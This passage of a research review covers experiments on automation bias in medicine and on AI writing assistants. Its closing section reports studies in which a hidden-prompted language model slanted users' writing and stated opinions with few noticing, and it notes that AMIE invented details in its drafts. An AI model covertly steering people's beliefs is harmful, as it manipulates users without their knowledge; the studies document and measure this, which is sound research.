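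The software also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. The other two groups had found nearly all of them unaided. Half of the scans in the study contained false alarms, but in practice false alarms would far outnumber correct flags because aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one, that software detects 91.2% of them and that it wrongly flags 16.5% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, that gives about 18 correct flags and 162 false alarms, so one flag in ten is real. (Kim and colleagues say one in nine, which is the ratio of correct flags to false ones.) If inexperienced radiologists behaved as they did in the study, the software would help them find about six more aneurysms per 1,000 patients and lead them to recommend about 65 unnecessary scans. They might accept those extra scans,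 since the radiologists in the study said that missing an aneurysm was far worse than a false alarm.

Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study that tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer, whereas Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The missing flags apparently led them to pass over cancers they would otherwise have caught. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

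### How far experience protects

In both radiology experiments, beginners moved furthest towards the AI's mistakes. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. But beginners aren't necessarily worse off following the AI more often. On the rough calculation above, the inexperienced radiologists would have got about half of the mammograms right alone, while the simulated AI was right on 70%, so they had more to gain from its advice than the veterans did.

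*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Most of the improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased.

Experience therefore reduces the influence of a wrong suggestion but doesn't reliably remove it. The doctors who benefit most from an AI are also the least able to catch its errors, which creates a practical difficulty for hospitals.

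### Explanations and warnings

In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch names several possible safeguards, including showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Other experiments have tested some of these ideas.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested explanations and warnings with 92 radiologists. Each radiologist rated both breasts in 15 mammography examinations, and 8 of the AI's 30 suggestions were wrong. In the first of two studies, one group could see only the suggestion. A second could also open a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image supposedly influenced the AI's suggestion. A third had the heatmap and a list of case attributes,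 such as the patient's age and the shape of a lump.

In the second study, all the radiologists received both kinds of explanation. Beforehand, one group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, another watched one about its weaknesses, and a third watched one about both, while a control group watched none. The radiologists followed right and wrong suggestions alike in every condition. Neither the explanations nor the warnings in the videos did much to reduce the influence of the wrong suggestions.

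Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations in a larger study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read descriptions of nine people with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers biased some of the models so that their errors followed a pattern.

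The clinicians' accuracy without the AI was around 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Predictions from an unbiased model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they came with explanations. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that biased predictions reduced accuracy significantly from the unaided level, even when clinicians could see the explanations.

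An explanation can fail for several reasons. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues note that a heatmap for a wrong suggestion may direct attention to the wrong part of the image, and that a sophisticated display can make a suggestion seem sound to someone who never checks it. To catch an error, the clinician needs evidence that conflicts with the AI's answer, and an explanation of that answer may not contain any.

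### Doctors trained to question AI

Radiologists who are new to an AI system might be unusually easy to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. *NEJM AI* published the trial in May 2026.

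Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. The doctors could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o, other medical resources, or both. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's original recommendations. The other half received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), the errors were subtle but serious, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

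In *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), the doctors named three possible diagnoses for each case, gave the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Every part was worth points, so a doctor who chose the wrong diagnosis could still earn credit for sound reasoning. Three graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

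| Measure | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although the AI was wrong in only three. If its errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted difference in the reasoning score was about 28 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors also affected only those doctors, the difference for them on these cases was around 40 points.

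These doctors could have ignored the AI's recommendations altogether, whereas in the mammography experiment a suggestion accompanied every image. Making the AI optional did not prevent the harm, at least among doctors who had just spent 20 hours learning to use it.

This amount of training wasn't enough to protect the doctors, but it may still have helped. As Sánchez notes, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so there is no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 10 points or 30.

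The same researchers then designed a trial of another safeguard, a display of how likely the AI is to be right. In their registered plan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), trained doctors again diagnose six cases, with errors in three of the AI's recommendations. One group sees the recommendations as plain text. The other also sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured signal for each case. The colour depends on the average confidence that three language models report in the recommendation. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is between that level and 100%, and green means all three models are completely confident.

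The idea has some support. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, whose experiment on advice from people and machines appears in the next part, found that doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so a warning might prompt a doctor who already has doubts to look again. A confidence label also improved accuracy somewhat in the student-prediction experiment by Rastogi and colleagues.

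Even if doctors do better with the display, the result will be hard to interpret. Doctors see the accuracy figure and the colours together, so the trial can't show which one helps. The accuracy figure comes from standard datasets, while half the recommendations in the trial are wrong. If the three models recognise the planted errors, doctors can improve their scores by distrusting every red recommendation, without examining the patient's details any more closely. They would then be relying on the colours instead of the recommendation, and an error that all three models missed would appear in green.

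### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A false laboratory result or a mistaken colleague could also have lowered the scores in the Pakistan trial. If so, the trial shows that doctors use the information they receive, not that they defer to a machine.

The trial can't resolve this objection because both groups received AI recommendations. It would need at least two more groups. One would receive the same wrong recommendations under a human colleague's name, to test whether the AI label matters. The other would diagnose the cases without recommendations, to measure the total harm from the errors.

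Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run the first of these comparisons with chest X-rays, in *Do as AI say*. In their experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients with written advice that was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

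Inaccurate advice sharply reduced accuracy, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. A doctor's stated distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that she will resist its mistakes.

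These results support the objection, but they also show how much individual doctors differ. When the advice was inaccurate, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Radiologists were thus less susceptible as a group, but years of experience did not significantly predict who would follow the bad advice. Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice, so some of the doctors who got both cases wrong might have done so anyway.

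For a hospital, it may not matter much whether doctors follow an AI because it is a machine or simply because it gives advice, since the patient receives the same wrong diagnosis either way. AI and human advice differ more in when and how often they arrive. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves. An AI can show them its answer before they have formed a view, and it can do so for every patient.

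### From test cases to patients

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good diagnostic tool would be. The table gives the share of wrong advice for each experiment whose design set that share.

| Study | Source of the advice | Cases with wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | simulated AI | 12 of 40 mammograms | cases with right advice |
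| Kim and colleagues | commercial software | 10 of 20 brain scans | same readers without AI |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | simulated AI | 8 of 30 breast ratings | cases with right advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | human experts | 2 of 8 chest X-rays | cases with right advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o with edits | 3 of 6 patient descriptions | doctors with unedited advice |

The experiments are useful for measuring how often people follow a wrong answer, but they provide little evidence on whether an AI improves care overall. In the simple model of the mammogram readers, a reader with unaided accuracy *a* who follows an AI with accuracy *p* in a share *f* of cases will be right in f × p + (1 − f) × a of them. She therefore does better with the AI whenever it is more accurate than she is. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the very experienced radiologists would be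 right on 71% of mammograms, about the same as alone. With one that is right 95% of the time, they would be right on 80%, even though they would follow its errors just as readily.

A large Swedish trial, which Sánchez also reviews, shows that a good tool can help in practice. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. The radiologists may still have followed some of the AI's mistakes, but any resulting losses were smaller than the gains.

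Rare errors might also be harder to catch. Participants who see a wrong suggestion every few cases have reason to stay alert, but a radiologist whose system has been right for months has much less reason to check it. She might follow a larger share of its errors than the participants did, even though she sees fewer of them. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate.

No patient's care depended on the answers, which could affect the results in either direction. Doctors may take more care when a mistake could hurt someone. But Kim and colleagues suspect that their radiologists searched more thoroughly than they would on a busy day, because the instructions told them to look for aneurysms. Two of the radiologists also said that at work they would feel obliged to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Experts who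 dismissed the false alarms in the study might therefore still order follow-up scans in a hospital.

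## Experiments on treatment recommendations and care plans

Treatment decisions are harder to check than diagnoses. Further tests can usually show whether a radiologist missed an aneurysm. In the drip example, the doctor would have ordered 40 millilitres an hour but signed an order for 56. Both rates could be acceptable, and nobody could tell afterwards which was better for that patient. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes "management reasoning" as choosing tests and treatments in light of guidelines, the patient's preferences, the limits of the health system and the likely course of the disease. Researchers have studied how to evaluate it much less than they have studied diagnosis.

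Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, give the example of a two-centimetre lump that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return, and a later one for someone the health system can follow up reliably. A patient reluctant to have a procedure might get a scan, and one with a short life expectancy might only need repeat imaging.

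An AI's plan can therefore change patients' care without causing anything that counts as an error. If its drafts always proposed an immediate biopsy, doctors might order more biopsies and be able to defend each one. Anchoring would then appear only as a difference from what the doctors would have done without the draft. Whether that difference harms patients depends on the standard that researchers choose.

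### Scoring a choice that has no single right answer

A panel of experts can serve as the standard for judging treatment choices. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked five specialists in psychiatric drugs to rate 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients. A drug scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a worst choice. Then 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose a drug in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios had no advice. In the other 12, a simulated AI recommended a best choice eight times and a worst choice four times, along with a list of reasonable alternatives.

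The clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with a right recommendation and 0.299 with a wrong one. The gain from right advice could be due to chance, but the loss from wrong advice was statistically significant. Right recommendations were twice as common as wrong ones, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the average with the AI was 0.356. The AI's recommendations alone would have scored 0.667.

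A rough estimate from these scores is that the wrong advice changed one choice in six. If clinicians took the worst-choice drug in a share *f* of cases and otherwise chose as they would have alone, their average score would be (1 − *f*) × 0.357. An average of 0.299 gives an *f* of about 0.16. Most clinicians chose their own drug, unlike the radiologists who stayed close to planted errors in the mammography experiment.

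A clinician could disagree with the panel's favourite drug and still treat the patient well, so the low scores don't show that the clinicians prescribed badly. American Psychiatric Association guidelines suggest four classes of antidepressant as first treatments, and average response rates are similar across classes, according to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*. The drop after wrong advice is better evidence of harm, because the panel had rated the wrongly recommended drugs as poor choices, such as venlafaxine for a patient with a history of heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

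Clinicians were about equally confident with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. Explanations didn't protect them from wrong advice. When a wrong recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history that supposedly supported it, the average score fell to 0.262. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians also tended to score lower, which makes sense if they were rejecting advice that was usually right.

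Even an expert panel can't say what the correct treatment is for some conditions, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, therefore measured how far advice moved the doses doctors chose. They used the AI Clinician, a system that learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients which doses were associated with better survival.

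In this experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors set hourly doses for 12 patients each, after four practice cases. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the AI's doses, the AI's doses with a simple explanation, or a chart of what other doctors had given similar patients. The table shows how far prescriptions differed from those doctors gave the same patients without advice.

| Advice | Average difference in fluid (ml per hour) | p-value |
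|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.87 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.002 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.007 |

The differences for vasopressors followed the same pattern. The measure counts changes in either direction, and two groups of doctors without advice would also differ by chance, so the AI did not cause all of the 90-millilitre difference. No doctor prescribed for the same patient both with and without advice, so each doctor's weight on advice cannot be calculated.

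The results also don't show that doctors prefer a machine's advice to a colleague's, because the AI gave a single dose while the chart of colleagues' doses showed a wide spread, and the two often suggested different amounts. When Gaube and colleagues changed only whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, the label made no significant difference.

Doctors' prescriptions became more varied when the advised dose was higher than the usual dose, and more similar when it was lower. This may be partly because a dose can't go below zero, which leaves less room for disagreement at the low end.

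In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors in a physical simulation prescribed for six patients with sepsis, then saw the AI's doses and could revise their own. They changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 cases (46%). The radiologists at Mars, by contrast, rarely changed their first answers. One reason may be that a doctor can move a dose slightly towards the AI's figure, while a radiologist has to reverse a finding.

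The doctors' first prescriptions varied widely despite having the same information, but doctors can still agree on which doses are dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a simulation with six sepsis patients, doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of the AI's advice as safe or unsafe. Researchers can therefore include an unsafe dose in the AI's advice and check whether doctors stop it, even without knowing which dose is best.

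### Accepting part of a plan

A plan usually combines several decisions, and an approver can accept some and reject others. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians using a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Each clinician treated four patients from real hospital records while thinking aloud, the first without the AI and the others with it. For both fluids and vasopressors, they could start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had usually done.

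The clinicians' decisions matched both parts of the AI's recommendation 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% when they didn't, which suggests a small effect. The share that matched the usual choice of senior doctors fell from 63% to 50% when clinicians saw the recommendation. Only six of the 36 decisions made with the AI that departed from that choice fully matched its recommendation. Some clinicians may have moved away from standard practice without adopting the AI's plan, but the differences were not statistically significant.

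The clinicians' comments while deciding show the AI's influence more clearly. Seven showed no sign that the AI had affected any decision. Three either accepted or rejected the whole recommendation, mostly depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it. The remaining 12 chose parts of it to follow, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiation".

In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, these 12 clinicians agreed with it about fluids or vasopressors but not both. Some accepted a treatment but postponed it. One planned to give fluids first and add the recommended vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Others rejected the AI's amounts, which were often far below what they usually gave.

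One clinician who agreed that a patient needed fluids was glad to let the AI decide how much. Someone approving an AI-drafted plan may likewise check the main decision carefully but accept the details, which can also affect the patient. Another clinician would have tried fluids but accepted the AI's recommendation of a vasopressor because the choice seemed a "coin toss". When several options look equally good, deferring to the AI appears to do no harm.

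Partial acceptance can also produce a plan that nobody evaluated as a whole. The AI had rated fluids and vasopressors in combination, so a clinician who accepted its recommendation for only one of them no longer had the combination it rated highest. Her treatment might still have been better, because nobody had tested the AI's ratings by using them to treat new patients. Eleven clinicians said they would want bedside information that the AI didn't have, such as an ultrasound or the patient's response to having their legs raised.

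A study that records only whether people accept or reject a plan would count most of these negotiated decisions as rejections and underestimate the AI's influence. Thinking aloud, however, relies on what people notice about themselves, so a clinician who moved towards the AI's dose without realising it would appear in the group that ignored the AI.

### Instructions and descriptions

An AI can either propose an action or describe a risk and leave the choice of action to the person. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this difference with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical training. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if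 they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American and whether it identified him as Muslim.

Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. One group saw advice phrased as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Another saw a description, in which the model flagged the call for risk of violence. Other groups received advice from an unbiased model in one of the two wordings, or no AI advice.

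The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means the man's identity made no difference, and a higher value means participants called the police more often for African-American men than for white men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion wasn't mentioned. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men.

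| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased AI, instruction | Biased AI, description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four values in the instruction column differ significantly from 1, and none of the others do. Instructions from the biased AI therefore led both groups to treat men differently by race and religion, which neither group had clearly done without the AI. The summaries stated race and religion openly, so participants may have guarded against bias, and Adam and colleagues can't rule out that people have their own biases in real emergencies.

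The strongest evidence that wording matters is in how often people followed the AI. When the biased AI instructed clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so rose 2.8-fold (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.4). When it only flagged a risk, it had no clear effect (odds ratio 0.9, 0.6 to 1.3). The improvement in the racial gap among clinicians is less certain, because the intervals for the two wordings overlap widely.

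Participants also followed good advice less when it came as a description. With the unbiased AI, the odds ratio for following the advice fell from 2.7 to 1.6 among clinicians and from 2.9 to 1.2 among non-clinicians. The two conditions differed in content as well as wording. When the model judged a call safe, participants in the description groups saw no flag, while those in the instruction groups saw a recommendation for medical help.

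An AI that drafts plans can't easily switch from recommending to describing, because a plan consists of actions. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that recommending an action always presupposes value judgments. In the crisis-line task, someone has to decide how much danger to a medical crew justifies sending armed police to a man who may be harmless. A flag leaves that decision to the person using the AI, but it isn't neutral, because the designers chose which risk to flag.

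### Choosing a plan for a real patient

In the experiments described so far, no patient's treatment depended on the answers. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) compared choices that determined patients' treatment with choices that didn't. Radiation oncologists at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto chose between two radiotherapy plans for each man with prostate cancer, one made by a machine-learning system and one by human planners, without knowing which was which. They first judged plans for 50 patients who had already been treated, then chose the plans that 50 new patients would receive.

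| Measure | Past patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made plan clinically acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine-made plan chosen | 83% | 61% |

The doctors still found most of the machine-made plans acceptable, but chose them much less often when patients were going to receive them. According to UroToday's *ASTRO 2022*, co-author Alejandro Berlin said in a conference talk that the machine-made plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases. The doctors chose these better plans 92% of the time for past patients and 71% of the time for new ones. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* reports that the researchers attributed the drop mainly to a change in the doctors' perceptions and preferences.

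The researchers offer several explanations for that change. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), senior author Thomas Purdie said that doctors seemed to return to the kind of plan they had used before when two plans were of similar quality. A familiar plan is easier to defend if something goes wrong, which matters less to someone judging an old case. In *Machine learning model creates treatment plans for patients with prostate cancer* (Gormely, 2021), McIntosh said that clinicians become more hesitant when lives are at stake.

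Doctors' suspicion of machines may also have contributed, even though the plans carried no labels. The researchers asked the doctors to guess which plan came from the machine, and according to Berlin's talk, the doctors tended to think the plans they preferred were human-made. They may have rejected plans that looked machine-made, or they may have picked the plan they liked and then assumed a person had made it.

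The study can't separate these explanations. The two phases had different patients and different numbers of doctors (seven in the first and nine in the second), and the researchers didn't randomly assign cases to be real or simulated. Still, a fall of 22 percentage points is a good reason not to assume that people follow an AI as readily at work as they do in an experiment.

The hospital adopted the system despite the hesitation. In later use with more than 100 patients, doctors chose a machine-made plan about 80% of the time. However, doctors then had two machine-made plans to choose from for each patient, which may have raised the share.

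### Plans drafted by language models

Goh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helped 92 doctors make management decisions. The doctors worked through up to five written cases based on real patients, receiving new information in stages. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on a scoring scheme written by experts, compared with 35.7% for the others. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

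The same group had obtained a different result in a trial on diagnosis. Sánchez reports that doctors in that trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In management, doctors using GPT-4 matched the model's score. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that differences in the tasks, the available information, the scoring or the way doctors used the model could explain the contrast.

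The scoring method is a plausible reason for the GPT-4 group's advantage in the management trial. The trial gave points for good answers and took none away for bad ones, so a doctor could raise her score by adding the model's suggestions to her own. Longer answers scored higher, and the GPT-4 group's advantage shrank to 3.7 points when the researchers adjusted for length. That adjustment may also remove some real benefit, since a doctor who thinks of more relevant steps will write more.

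A separate rating of possible harm found little difference between the groups. The likelihood of harm was rated high for 4.2% of answers written with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those written without it, and medium for 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively. GPT-4 and the doctors who used it earned similar scores, but this doesn't prove that the doctors adopted its plans, because different plans can earn the same score.

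Doctors in that trial chose what to ask the model. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an arrangement closer to approving a finished draft. Google's medical AI system AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, without giving medical advice. It then wrote a note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced physician reviewed the interview and the drafts, could edit them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

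For comparison, two groups of clinicians did AMIE's part of the job in the same scenarios. One group was early-career doctors, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. The reviewing physicians didn't know who or what had written each draft.

| Outcome | AMIE's drafts | Early-career doctors' drafts | Nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' drafts |
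|---|---|---|---|
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| No clinically significant reason to edit the message | 55% | 58.3% | 45% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

The 93.3% approval rate includes messages that the physicians changed. The closest figure to a rate of approval without edits is 55%, the share of AMIE's messages that the physicians saw no clinically significant reason to edit. They found such a reason in half of the plans, more often than in any other part of AMIE's notes.

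The physicians often added important tests or moved the patient to more urgent care. They also corrected details that AMIE had invented and shortened its notes, which were much longer than the clinicians' notes. They commonly cut AMIE's justification for its diagnosis, which made the notes easier to read but removed reasoning that a later doctor could have checked.

The reviewers' edits did not reliably improve AMIE's work. Independent physicians rated the diagnosis as better after editing in 6.7% of scenarios and worse in 21.7%. Edits tended to improve follow-up recommendations but worsen the choice of tests. AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the next steps that the scenarios listed as correct, so the reviewers had plenty to add. The independent physicians judged that 43.3% of the messages lacked appropriate edits. They may have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note needs.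 AMIE's diagnoses were also already strong, so edits had more room to make them worse than better.

A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has caught a draft's mistakes. It isn't evidence of automation bias either, because the physicians didn't know which drafts came from the AI and approved drafts by nurse practitioners and physician assistants just as often. The software may have raised the approval rate, since several physicians said in interviews that it gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient.

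Reviewing AMIE's drafts took about 40% less time than doctors in an earlier study had spent on full consultations by text. The reviewers never planned treatment for these patients without a draft, so the study can't show how much the drafts changed their decisions.

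## Co-writing experiments that shifted people's stated opinions

The doctor who changed the draft's 80 millilitres to 56 may still think 40 was right, or she may now believe in 56. Her signature doesn't show which, and the clinical experiments mostly recorded people's decisions rather than their beliefs afterwards. In co-writing experiments, an AI suggests words while a person writes, and researchers record both the text and the opinions the person states once the assistant is gone. If those opinions shift along with the texts, one AI draft may influence how an approver judges the next.

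### An assistant that took sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that criticised it. The researchers chose the topic because it matters politically but isn't so controversial that most people have fixed views.

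About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, a suggested continuation appeared in grey, letter by letter. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing. The suggestions came from the language model GPT-3. The researchers placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. The suggestions still switched sides whenever a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested supported the intended side. For sentences that the participant had begun and the model finished, the share was 62%.

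Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. The supportive assistant multiplied the odds of a sentence arguing "good" by 2.04, which corresponds to a rise from 28% to about 44%. The critical assistant multiplied the odds of "bad" by 2.0, which corresponds to a rise from 38% to about 55%.

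Most participants did not leave the writing to the assistant, even though they earned only $1.50 for a task that took six minutes on average. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and 25% together with the model, and accepted 11.5% from the model unchanged. About one in four participants accepted none of the model's suggestions, while one in ten let it write more than three-quarters of the post.

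Convenience still explains part of the slant. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). On average, using an assistant moved the score by 0.29 towards the view the assistant favoured. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants set their own pace, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the topic. The comparison also covers only what participants wrote, not the opinions they reported holding.

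For beliefs, the researchers used a survey after the writing task, and they did not put the main question first, so that its link to the essay would be less obvious. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society. Among people who had written with the supportive assistant, 45% did. The researchers express the size of the shift as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual answers:

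d = (average with the assistant − average without it) / standard deviation

With the supportive assistant, ten more people in every hundred said "good" than in the control group, and the effect size implies that about eight fewer said "not good". To see this, count "good" as 1, "undecided" as 0 and "not good" as −1. In the control group, 35% said "good" and 33% "not good", which gives an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. The supportive assistant's effect of d = 0.22 is then a rise of 0.22 × 0.82 = 0.18. The extra "good" answers account for 0.10 of that, which leaves 0.08 for the drop in "not good" answers. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by d = 0.19, so the mere presence of a writing tool can't explain the result.

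A d of 0.2 is small. If answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the supportive group would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect on the posts was larger, at d = 0.5. Some of that gap may come from the survey, which measured opinion crudely, with a single three-option question. But the gap also suggests that people wrote posts containing arguments they only partly adopted. If so, anyone who reads an AI-assisted text as a record of its writer's opinion will overestimate how much the AI changed that opinion.

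### A slant that few people noticed

At the end of the experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the suggestions had been reasonable and balanced. Of those who shared the assistant's view, 10% said no, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. About a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed, thought it had inspired or changed their argument. When asked to guess the study's purpose, about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

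Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion". A language model that produces some opinions more often than others makes those opinions easier to express, and its users drift towards them. The idea extends the default effect from actions to opinions. Unlike ordinary persuasion, latent persuasion doesn't require anyone to compose a message to convince an audience, or even to intend the influence, because a model can pick up a bias from its training data. It is also harder to spot than a pre-filled box on a form, since each suggestion looks like a reasonable way to finish the sentence.

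The researchers in this study did not ask for participants' opinions before the writing task, because stating a view may make people feel committed to it. This is also the main worry about a judge-first order. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed before joining the discussion. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people who had adopted its view apparently remembered having always held it.

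This doesn't undo the main result. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the assistant still caused the difference between them at the end. But it's unclear whose opinions changed. The supportive assistant may have persuaded a few critics or many undecided people, and some participants may even have moved away from its position. The control group also wrote a post, and writing may have changed its members' opinions. In that case, part of the assistants' effect was to prevent or redirect a change that would have happened anyway. The figures on who noticed the slant are also less certain, because the researchers used the remembered opinions to sort participants into those who agreed with the assistant and those who did not.

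### Live suggestions compared with a list

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including four members of the 2023 team, filled this gap in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Science Advances, March 2026). Its two experiments had a total of 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

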